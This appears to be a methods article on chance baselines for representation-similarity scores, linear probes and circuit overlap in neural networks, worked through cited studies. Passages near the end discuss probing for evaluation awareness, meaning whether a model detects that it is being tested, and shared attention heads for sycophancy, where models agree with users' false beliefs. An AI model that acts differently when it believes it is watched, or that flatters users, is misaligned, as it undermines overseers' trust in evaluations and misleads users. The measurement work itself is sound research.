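With 1,000 inputs and 250 directions per layer, α and β are both about 0.25. If the tables are unrelated, the mean squared correlation is still 0.25. The upper edge is (2 × √(0.25 × 0.75))², or 0.75, so the largest correlation is about 0.87. This maximum usually varies by less than 0.01 between draws. The usual SVCCA score averages the correlations rather than their squares, and integrating √x against the density gives 0.44.

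The same calculation for other numbers of directions, with 1,000 inputs throughout, gives these chance levels:

| Directions per layer | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 750 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 (501 of them) |

When p = q is small relative to n, the mean correlation is roughly 0.85 √(p/n), so it falls slowly as n grows. With 250 directions per layer, increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers it only from 0.44 to 0.13, whereas CKA between two layers with 250 equal directions would drop from 0.25 to 0.025.

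Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the distribution is the same whatever the covariances within each table, and they cite extensions to non-Gaussian data. In ten years of weekly returns on 80 "cyclical" and 80 "defensive" stocks, the histogram of squared correlations closely follows the Wachter curve. They interpret correlations beyond the upper edge as signals. The theory requires roughly independent rows, but neighbouring image positions and tokens from the same passage are dependent. Such data behave like a smaller sample, so the true chance level is higher than a formula using the full row count gives.

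### When the score carries no information

Kornblith and colleagues make a stronger objection, which applies to every score that ignores invertible linear transformations. Suppose X and Y each have n rows, at least n columns and rank n. Some invertible matrix A then turns X into Y, so that XA = Y. (If both tables are square, A is X⁻¹Y.) For any third representation Z, a score s that ignores such transformations must satisfy

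$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

The canonical correlation between two layers X and Y is 1 when either layer's subspace fills the whole sample space, because that subspace then contains every direction of the other layer. This holds even if X is a trained layer and Y is a table of noise. A layer can fill the space once its width reaches n, the number of samples, or n − 1 if the data are centred.

Subtracting a chance level doesn't help here, because every possible score, including the chance level, is 1. The analyst has to add inputs, remove directions, or use a score that takes variance into account. Adding inputs may not be practical. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, so a comparison could require more data than training did.

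### How truncation and weighting change the chance level

SVCCA's truncation removes directions, so p and q become the numbers of principal components kept. The variance threshold is therefore the main influence on the chance level.

For example, suppose that with 1,000 inputs the variance along a layer's i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i². A 90% variance threshold keeps 6 directions, 99% keeps 57 and 99.9% keeps 378. Two unrelated layers with this spectrum would have SVCCA scores of about 0.07, 0.20 and 0.54. Their CKA would be about 0.0025 in each case, since CKA doesn't use a threshold. Truncation also does little to reduce this bias when the spectrum is flat. In isotropic noise with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, keeping 99% of the variance takes well over 900 directions, so most of the correlations still equal 1.

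Keeping a fixed share of variance also gives different layers different chance levels, because one layer may need 30 directions to reach 99% and the next may need 300. SVCCA can then rise and fall across layers only because the spectrum changes. Keeping the same number of directions in every layer would hold the chance level constant, but it would discard more variance in some layers than in others. This loss may matter little. Raghu and colleagues found that, in a layer of 512 units, the first 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

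Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps all the directions but averages the correlations unequally. Kornblith and colleagues write it as

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

where hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction in X's subspace and xⱼ is the vector of X's j-th unit. Directions that account for more of X's activity get more weight. This can help when the networks share their high-variance directions, but it does not lower the chance level. If Y is Gaussian noise, it has no tendency to line up with X's important directions, so the weights are unrelated to the correlations and the weighted average has the same expected value as the plain one. PWCCA on two unrelated layers of 250 units and 1,000 inputs therefore also averages 0.44.

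Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each similarity score, they checked how often a layer's highest-scoring match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% for SVCCA using the mean correlation, 15.1% for SVCCA using the mean squared correlation, and 11.1% for PWCCA. Guessing among ten layers would be right about 10% of the time. No variance threshold they tried for SVCCA revealed the layer structure.

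Chance levels could scramble such a ranking by themselves only if they varied between layers. In a second experiment on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score did clearly better than guessing. This result is consistent with unequal widths contributing to the problem, although the architecture and data also changed.

### Numerical problems

Computing canonical correlations usually involves inverting XᵀX. If the number of inputs is close to the number of columns, some of this matrix's eigenvalues are close to 0, and inversion magnifies rounding errors in those directions. With more columns than n − 1, the inverse does not exist. Software may still return numbers, for instance by using a pseudo-inverse or adding a small constant to the diagonal, and the result can depend on that choice. Truncation removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which was one reason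 for developing SVCCA.

Correlations near 1 cause further trouble in a recent variant. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use SVCCA to link a language model's attention heads into a graph and relate the graph's structure to reasoning performance. They sum atanh ρ over the canonical correlations ρ, capping ρ slightly below 1 because atanh is infinite there. Any correlation that must equal 1 then contributes an amount that depends only on the cap, 3.8 for a cap of 0.999 and 7.3 for a cap of 0.999999.

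With enough examples, no correlation has to equal 1. Some of the graphs use up to 400, which would be enough for two heads with 128 retained directions each, but their largest correlation would still be about 0.93 by chance. Adding the correlations instead of averaging them also makes the score more sensitive to the number of directions, since doubling that number in both heads multiplies the chance total by at least 2.8. Huang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring pairs of heads as the graph's edges, so heads with flatter spectra could gain edges just because they retain more directions. They compare each graph with randomized graphs that keep each head's number of edges, which tests how the edges are arranged but not how many each head has.

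### Recovering the true correlation

Random-matrix theory can undo the inflation in a simple case. Suppose the two layers share one direction with true correlation ρ and are otherwise unrelated. Write a = n/p and b = n/q. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that in large Gaussian samples the largest squared correlation approaches

$$z=\frac{\big((a-1)\rho^2+1\big)\big((b-1)\rho^2+1\big)}{\rho^2\,ab}\qquad\text{if}\quad \rho^2>\frac{1}{\sqrt{(a-1)(b-1)}}$$

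Below that threshold, it stays at the upper edge of the Wachter distribution, as if nothing were shared.

With 1,000 inputs and 250 directions per layer, the threshold for ρ² is one third, or 0.58 for ρ. A true correlation of 0.5 does not visibly change the largest observed correlation, which stays at 0.87, and a true correlation of 0.7 raises it only to 0.88. To estimate the true correlation from an observed one, the analyst solves a quadratic equation for ρ² and takes the root above the threshold. An observed 0.90 corresponds to a true value of about 0.76. In this example, the estimated direction in each layer lies about 33 degrees from the true one, so anyone interpreting it would be working with a mixture of signal and noise.

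Two trained networks probably share many directions of varying strength, so this formula suits a claim about one strong correlation better than it suits an SVCCA average.

Estimating the correlation on held-out data is another option, but it is also biased. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated pairs of datasets with one known association. Correlations were too high in the data used for fitting. Cross-validated correlations were too low by a similar amount, because imprecise weights capture the association less well in new data. The two estimates can therefore give a rough range for the true value.

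The error depended mainly on the number of samples per feature, counting the features of both datasets. Helmer and colleagues put the typical figure in studies linking brain and behaviour at about 5. The row for 100 directions in the table above corresponds to this figure, and its largest correlation by chance is 0.60. The example with 250 directions has 2 samples per feature. In two real collections of brain scans and behavioural measures, about 1,000 people were too few for stable weights, and 20,000 were enough.

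### Testing the second correlation and beyond

Shuffling the inputs gives a valid test of the first canonical correlation, and of whether the SVCCA mean is evidence of any relationship. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* describes this kind of shuffling as widely used. Claims about how many directions two networks share need more care. The obvious next step is to compare the observed second correlation with the second correlations from the shuffles.

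Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) show in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* that this produces too many false positives. Suppose the tables share exactly one direction, which the first correlation captures. The second correlation is then the largest that chance produces in the remaining directions. The shuffled tables share nothing, so their second correlation is only the second largest that chance produces. The real second correlation therefore tends to exceed the shuffled one, even though the tables share no second direction.

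In their remedy, the analyst runs the analysis once and replaces each table's columns with its canonical variables. If one table has more columns, the analyst also keeps its leftover directions so that no variation is lost. To test the k-th correlation, the analyst drops the first k − 1 variables from both tables before shuffling and recomputing. The adjusted p-value for the k-th correlation is the largest p-value among the first k tests, so a weaker correlation never looks more significant than a stronger one. Testing stops at the first non-significant correlation. The method assumes at least as many inputs as the two tables have columns combined, so it can't be used on the widest layers unless the analyst truncates them first.

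Regressing out a nuisance variable, such as image brightness or sentence length, makes the residuals depend on one another, so shuffling them is no longer valid. Winkler and colleagues first transform the residuals into a smaller set of rows that can be shuffled.

Any selection that used both tables should also be repeated in each shuffle. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* re-tested a study that had selected the brain-connectivity features most correlated with clinical symptoms and then run canonical correlation on the same patients. The ordinary significance test did not account for this selection, so the re-test shuffled the symptoms 1,999 times and repeated both the selection and the analysis each time.

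Another response is to use a score with a fixed chance level. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) count how often two representations agree on which of two inputs lies closer to a third. For independent representations without ties, the expected score is one half, whatever the sample size or width. The score depends on distances, so it measures something different from canonical correlation, and individual scores still vary around one half. Studies that keep SVCCA can calibrate scores against shuffled data, a method Gröger and colleagues use on vision and language models.

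### Sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma models

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used SVCCA to argue that language models of different sizes learn similar concepts. They compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often say what a feature responds to. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then applied SVCCA to the autoencoders' weights for the paired features, so the rows of each table are features instead of inputs.

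The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Neighbouring pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, so the result does not depend on picking the best pair. Early layers scored around 0.35. As a baseline, Son and colleagues paired the features at random, which gave average scores between 0.005 and 0.034.

Finite-sample bias therefore explains almost none of the 0.73. By the rule of 0.85 √(p/n), a chance score of 0.02 with 16,000 pairs of features would correspond to about nine retained directions. So if the calculation followed the standard definition, the score probably reflects agreement along a few dominant directions rather than between the dictionaries as a whole.

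The random baseline rises a lot when Son and colleagues restrict the comparison to features for particular concepts, which leaves fewer rows. Features for emotion and time scored 0.62 against a random average of 0.13, and those for nature and people scored 0.63 against 0.17. Features for country and people scored only 0.03, below their random average of 0.13. A single cutoff for the whole paper would have been misleading, since the 0.17 baseline is five times the highest baseline for the full dictionaries.

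Random pairing omits the search for each feature's best-correlated partner. A stricter null would shuffle which text one model's activations correspond to, repeat the matching and then run SVCCA. The omission is probably less serious than in the depression study, because the matching uses activations and the score uses weights. But matching on shuffled text could still pair frequently firing features with each other, and if such features also have distinctive weights, the score would rise without any shared concepts. The random baseline therefore rules out chance as the source of the 0.73, but it cannot distinguish shared concepts from similar firing rates.

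## Probe accuracy with few examples and many dimensions

Canonical correlation finds a weighted sum of columns in each of two tables. A linear probe fits a single weighted sum to a column of labels, and it has the same weakness because, with enough columns, some weighted sum fits any labels. Most probing studies therefore test the probe on inputs it has not seen. Scores on these held-out inputs also have a chance level, which depends on the number of test items, the number of layers the analyst tries, and how closely the test items resemble the training items.

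### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a linear classifier can fit in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965). Take n points in d dimensions and give each one a label of 0 or 1. The labelling is separable if some flat boundary through the origin has all the 0s on one side and all the 1s on the other. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labellings is

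$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Each separable labelling of n points extends to at least one separable labelling of n + 1 points, since the new point falls on one side of the boundary. It extends to two if some boundary that produces the labelling can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then changes only that point's label. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d − 1) labellings. So C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), and the sum above solves this recursion.

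Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives a coin-tossing probability. The share of labellings that are separable equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. With up to d points this is certain, so every labelling is separable. With 2d points it is exactly one half, by symmetry. In high dimensions the change is abrupt: for d = 4,096, about 98% of labellings are separable at 8,000 points and about 1% at 8,400. (An intercept, which most probes have, counts as one extra dimension.)

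A linear probe on a layer of 4,096 units can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on 500 sentences for every possible labelling, including labels assigned by coin flip. Its training accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes anything. A penalty on large weights may lower the accuracy, but the result then depends partly on the size of the penalty. Having most of the variance in a few directions helped with CKA, but it doesn't help here, because the probe's boundary can use directions along which the activations barely vary.

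Training accuracy stays inflated well beyond 2d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. With 10d examples, a least-squares probe still fits coin-flip labels with about 63% accuracy on its training data. For a regression probe with p input columns, a single target and n examples, the shuffling formula for canonical correlation gives a chance-level average training R² (the share of the target's variance that the probe explains) of p/(n − 1).

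### Held-out accuracy under shuffled labels

Held-out accuracy is different because the probe is fitted without the test labels. If those labels are coin flips, each prediction is right with probability 0.5, whether the layer has 10 units or 10,000 and whether or not the probe is linear. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5/√m for m independent test items.

With 100 test items, the standard error is 0.05, so a probe that has learned nothing scores between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time. Reporting the best layer also raises the expected score. The largest of 32 independent normal draws is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 layers would score about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.05, or 0.60.

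| Test items | Standard error | Expected best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.51 |

Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and share test items. The expected best score is therefore somewhat lower than in the table. An analyst can measure it by repeating the search over layers in every shuffle.

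*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) gives enough detail to compare with these figures. The researchers trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They then used a language model to rewrite every pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial styles. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using every second layer of four models, and tested them on the other 100 questions, which gave 200 test variants per style.

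Mishra and colleagues measure probe performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Its chance level is also 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.041 when each class has 100 items. For each model and style, they report the layer that does best on the test set itself.

With shuffled training labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. The best layer's score averaged 0.557 across the 16 combinations of model and style, and ranged from 0.497 to 0.622. These best-layer scores are close to what we would expect by chance. Each model has 13 to 17 probed layers, so the best layer should score about 0.57 by chance. The highest chance score over all 240 combinations of layer and style should be about 0.61 or 0.62, assuming each used the 200 held-out variants.

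The real labels gave best-layer scores of 0.710 to 0.770, so chance does not explain the main result. But the paper's main text compares these best-layer scores with the shuffled average of 0.488. The like-for-like baseline is 0.557, which reduces the margin by about a quarter for the highest real score and about a third for the lowest.

The distinction matters more in a smaller replication on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance-exam questions, which had only 20 questions left for testing. With 40 variants, the standard error of AUROC is about 0.09, and the best of 13 to 17 independent layers would score about 0.66 on meaningless labels. All four models scored below that on clinical notes, between 0.510 and 0.637, so none of these scores is clear evidence of a signal. The textbook scores of 0.72 to 0.80 are more convincing.

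Fixing the layer in advance lowers the baseline. Mishra and colleagues applied the original MedQA probes to 500 unaltered MedMCQA questions, using the layers already chosen on MedQA, and AUROC averaged 0.561. That is almost identical to the average best-layer score for shuffled labels, but it involved no layer search on the new questions. With 1,000 test variants, the standard error is about 0.018, so the score probably reflects a weak real signal.

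Mishra and colleagues shuffled only the training labels and kept the real test labels. A direction fitted to random labels can then align by chance with a feature that correlates with correctness, giving an AUROC well above or below 0.5 even on a very large test set. Answer length is a likely candidate because the rewriting model tended to make correct answers slightly longer. A classifier that used only word count reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions, about as good as the probes.

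Shuffling labels cannot rule out this explanation, because it breaks every link to correctness, including the one between length and correctness. Mishra and colleagues therefore retrained the probes on the original answer options, where word count scores only 0.52. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.653, compared with 0.775 on textbook-style rewrites. The researchers conclude that the signal is not a length artefact. Some signal does remain without the length cue, but length may still account for part of the difference between the two scores.

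### Leakage and uneven classes

Held-out accuracy also rises when test items are near-copies of training items. Suppose a dataset contains two lightly reworded versions of every sentence, and a random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe with thousands of dimensions can memorise the label of the training version and repeat it for the test version. If the analyst shuffles labels row by row, the two versions get unrelated labels, so memorising no longer helps. Null accuracy then falls to 0.5, and the leak looks like a real signal. Giving both versions the same random label keeps the leak in the null baseline.

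A better approach is to remove the leak by splitting the data in whole groups. Mishra and colleagues keep all variants of a question on the same side of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does the same for its reasoning probes, which predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into a direct-answer prompt makes the model answer correctly. Its 1.77 million labelled states per layer for Llama 3.1 8B come from only 9,120 questions, and states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

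Correlations between test examples also widen the null distribution. If 100 test sentences come from ten documents, and both the label and the probe's prediction are constant within each document, the test set is effectively ten independent items. The standard error of the accuracy is then 0.16 instead of 0.05.

Uneven classes also raise accuracy. On average only 17% of the Llama states lead to a correct answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. The study balances the classes for training and reports AUROC, on which such a probe would score 0.5. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) probed for the number of open brackets in Python code, where a few counts are far more common than the rest. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, differed by up to 0.55.

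### Control tasks and their critics

Words recur in language, so test text contains near-copies of training examples. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks include this overlap in the baseline by giving each word the same random tag in the training and test text. They draw the tags according to how common each one is in the real data. A probe that could have succeeded by memorising words then has low selectivity.

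In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 experiments on ELMo, an early language model, linear probes were much more selective than probes with hidden layers, although both tagged parts of speech about equally well. This may be because, by Cover's theorem, a linear probe on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional layers can fit arbitrary two-way labels for only about 2,050 word types, and an English corpus has tens of thousands. Probes on the first layer had slightly higher tagging accuracy than probes on the second, but those on the second were substantially more selective.

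Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to this approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\ \ge\ H(T)-\mathrm{CE}$$

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and CE is the probe's expected loss (cross-entropy) on new data. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so preferring a weaker probe because it is more selective makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a network computes its layers from the sentence, so no layer can contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. If different sentences always produce different activations, the layer contains exactly as much, and the question of whether it "encodes" part of speech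 has a trivial answer. They would instead compare the representation with a simpler one of the same words, such as an embedding that ignores context.

They are right about information, but most probing claims are about how easily a simple readout can recover a property, which mutual information doesn't measure. They also advise using the best probe, but when examples are scarce, that isn't necessarily the most flexible one. With 500 sentences, a very flexible probe may have a high held-out loss and give a useless bound.

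Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease directly. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the representations, and count the bits needed. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go at full cost, log₂ K bits each for K classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat:

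$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and the final block ends at example n. Every label after the first block is held out when the probe predicts it, so fitting past labels perfectly saves nothing by itself. For coin-flip labels, the total is on average at least n bits.

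Description length can separate two layers with the same final accuracy. Suppose a probe trained on 500 binary labels eventually predicts new labels with 90% accuracy and assigns 90% probability to each prediction. Each label then takes about 0.47 bits to encode. If the probe is at chance for the first 50 labels and then reaches this level, the total is about 261 bits. If it is at chance for the first 400, the total is about 447 bits. In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished real tasks from control tasks even where accuracy did not, and it depended less than accuracy on the choice of probe.

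Some recent work omits control tasks. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probe language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. The models themselves do little better than guessing at choosing between 1, 2 and 3, but the probes recover the count from early and middle layers. Datta et al. argue in an appendix that control tasks do not apply because the training and test sets share no words, so memorising labels does not help on the test set. They add that the probe is a single linear layer and that a token's identity does not directly reveal its letters.

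The argument about memorisation is correct. If the training and test sets share no words, accuracy on a control task would fall to about chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. But a probe could still beat chance by using word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any common letter. Different words can also share their final token, from which Datta and colleagues take the activations, so a probe could learn, for example, that words ending in "ness" have at least two s's. Testing words of equal length, or holding out final tokens as well as words, would address these shortcuts more directly than a control task.

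Control tasks have the same limits when the unit is a sentence. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer of seven models for every language except Igbo. The raw accuracies were high and, alone, would have suggested more uniform results. For news topics, where the label belongs to a whole article, Aduah and Meyer consider control tasks inapplicable and compare with an untrained network instead. If no article occurs twice, giving each one a fixed random label is the same as shuffling the labels.

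### When to shuffle within groups

The reasoning probes could use a different shortcut, the position of a state, because copying an early state succeeds more often than copying a late one. A full shuffle would remove this shortcut from the null by making success equally likely at every position. The study's two position-based controls both keep the shortcut.

| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
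|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains only a little of the average score. Shuffling labels within positions is the more realistic baseline because it keeps the actual success rates. Assigning one random label to each position is a harsher baseline because a probe that can decode the position exactly can predict the label perfectly. On a multi-step arithmetic task, Llama's probe scored 0.879 with real labels and 0.747 with one random label per position. Readers need this comparison to judge how much of a score like 0.75 could come from position alone.

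Neither control preserves each question's success rate. Some questions may be so easy that copying almost any state works, and a probe that recognised these questions would score well without distinguishing good states from bad ones in the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling labels within each question would include the accuracy gained this way in the null baseline. In general, labels should be shuffled within groups that share the factor being ruled out as an explanation for the score. To claim that a probe detects more than position, shuffle within positions, and to claim that it distinguishes states within a question, shuffle within questions.

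Labels that are constant within a group have to be shuffled between whole groups. For example, if every sentence in a document has the same topic label, shuffling within documents changes nothing. The reasoning study uses the same principle to test whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same reasoning type. Its 600 transfer scores are not independent, because each task appears in many of them, so it shuffles the reasoning types across the 25 tasks rather than across the scores. None of 100,000 shuffles gives as large a difference between same-type and different-type transfer as the real labels do.

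### Random directions

Some studies compare a probe with random directions in activation space instead of retraining it on shuffled labels. This is usually a weaker test because random directions aren't fitted to the labels. In the earlier example of 500 sentences with coin-flip labels and 4,096 dimensions, random directions would classify about 50% of the training sentences correctly, give or take 2 percentage points, and the fitted probe would classify 100%. The probe would beat thousands of random directions even though there was nothing to learn. A probe refitted to reshuffled labels would also score 100%, showing that fitting alone can produce that score. Refitting also reproduces the effects of uneven classes, and those of leakage if near-copies keep the same label.

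The difference is smaller when the analyst does not fit the probe to the kind of data it is tested on. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a model is being tested. They computed it by averaging the activation differences within 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They checked whether the direction separated 100 ordinary chat prompts from 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, and they concluded from a random-probe control that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

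With 200 test prompts, the best of 64 unrelated layers would score about 0.60, so sampling noise alone is an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that chat prompts and benchmark prompts differ in subject and style. Random directions partly guard against this, because if the two kinds of prompt lie far apart along a direction with high variance, many random directions will separate them too. But a random direction is as likely to score 0.3 as 0.7, so the average stays near 0.5 and the comparison has to use the spread of scores. Heidari and colleagues could also swap the labels within a random selection of the 16 pairs and recompute the direction. This again shuffles within groups, and it preserves the wording of the prompts and the method of estimating the direction.

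They also used the random baseline to test whether prompts that the probe rates as evaluation-like tend to be those where the model writes that it is being tested. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188. In four of the six models, the peak correlation was below the peak for random directions, so there was little evidence of a link between the probe's score and what the model writes.

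Random directions are most common as a baseline in ablation experiments, which delete a direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model does its task. Jiang found that activations usually vary tens of times more along a probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting the probe's direction removes more of the activations regardless of what it represents. To control for this, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 that best matched the probe's variance. Deleting these still did almost no damage, so variance alone did not explain the harm from deleting the probe's direction.

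The random baseline also needs to delete the same number of directions as the probe-based test. In a transformer with layers 128 units wide, deleting 100 probe-derived directions removed 93% of the model's above-chance accuracy at tracking nested brackets, but deleting 100 random directions removed 59%. The contrast was much clearer with 32 directions, where the figures were 83% and 4%.

### Rival quantities in belief-state probes

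Some probes are so unlikely to succeed by chance that a shuffled null adds little. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces the visible symbols. They probed for the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state after reading the sequence so far. Their probe is a regression on a layer's first k principal components, trained on about 3,277 sequences and tested on the rest.

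Even if each sequence contributed only one row, the formula p/(n − 1) gives a chance training R² of 0.07 for 243 components and 0.63 for all 2,048 units of the layer. From the second layer onwards, a probe on 243 components decoded the belief state almost perfectly on held-out sequences, so the relationship is real. But the belief state is a function of the symbols, so a probe could reconstruct it from a representation that kept a good record of recent symbols.

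Dai and colleagues compared the belief state with quantities that other prediction algorithms would compute, and tested which ones the model uses. They replaced activations from one sequence with those from another and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. A bigram statistic, which predicts the next symbol from the current one alone, was highly decodable in both settings they compared. But changing it had almost no effect on the model's output in the setting where good prediction requires tracking beliefs over a long context. In OLMo-2-1B, a small model that predicted these sequences poorly, the belief state was also highly decodable, but even replacing a layer's entire activation at a given position did not steer the prediction.

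## What chance predicts for overlapping neighbours, components and directions

Circuit studies look for parts of a network smaller than a whole layer. An analyst scores every component by its effect on a task and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the task's circuit. The components may be individual neurons or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). When the circuits for two tasks have many components in common, papers often conclude that the tasks share a mechanism. But some overlap occurs by chance, and the amount depends on the number of candidate components and how evenly selection is spread across them.

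### Two random sets

Suppose an analyst picks two sets of K components independently from the same N. Each member of the first set has a probability of K/N of also being in the second, so the expected number in common is K²/N. The number in common, x, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[x]=\frac{K^2}{N}$$

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used this null to compare two tasks in twelve language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. The other, which the paper calls lying, contrasts true and false factual statements. For each task, Pandey measured how much each head's output changes between the two kinds of prompt, then kept the top √N heads. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, the two sets of 34 had 25 heads in common. The overlap expected by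 chance is 34²/1,152, or about 1 head, with a standard deviation of about 1. Five or more shared heads would occur about once in 400 random draws.

The size of the ratio to chance is less informative than it looks. With K = √N, the expected overlap is always about 1, so "25 times chance" means about 25 shared heads. The highest possible ratio also grows with the number of heads in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks share 13 of 15 heads, or 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B, they share 57 of 72. That is a smaller fraction, but it is 56 times chance. Pandey points out this inflation and also reports the shared fraction. The inflation is worse for three sets, whose expected overlap is K³/N². When Pandey added a third task, agreeing with opinions, the three tasks shared only four heads in Gemma-2-2B, which was 51 times chance.

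The Jaccard index has a chance level that depends mainly on density, the share p = K/N of all components in each set. The expected intersection is about p²N and the union about 2pN − p²N, so

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}$$

| Share of components in each set | Chance Jaccard |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

Unrelated sets therefore have a Jaccard index of about 0.33 when each contains half the network, but the same value is strong evidence that the sets are related when each contains ten heads out of hundreds. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. They compared the ten heads that contribute most to the trigger's effect with the ten that best carry the output language in ordinary text.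 The Jaccard index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads, and they report a chance level below 0.01. In a model with 512 heads, three or more shared heads would occur by chance less than once in 1,500 comparisons.

### Nearest neighbours

The neighbour score mKNN compares two such sets for every input, each holding k of the n − 1 other inputs. The expected number in common is therefore k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives

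$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With Huh and colleagues' 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. This is exactly the average score over all shuffles of the pairing, whatever the data, because a shuffle gives every other input the same chance of landing in a given neighbourhood. The chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs but, unlike CKA's, not on the width of the layers or how their variance is spread. With 10 neighbours, a score of 0.10 is about ten times chance for 1,024 inputs but no better than chance for 100.

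Individual scores still scatter around this average. High-dimensional data often contain hubs, inputs that are close neighbours of many others. If both representations have hubs, a shuffle can pair hubs in one with hubs in the other by chance, so the scatter is wider than if every neighbourhood were drawn independently.

Coarse structure in the inputs can also raise mKNN well above 0.01. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 32 topics of 32 each. If both networks place an input's 10 nearest neighbours within its topic but otherwise arrange the inputs independently, the expected overlap is 10/31, or about 0.32. As with probes, showing any finer agreement requires a baseline that shuffles inputs within topics.

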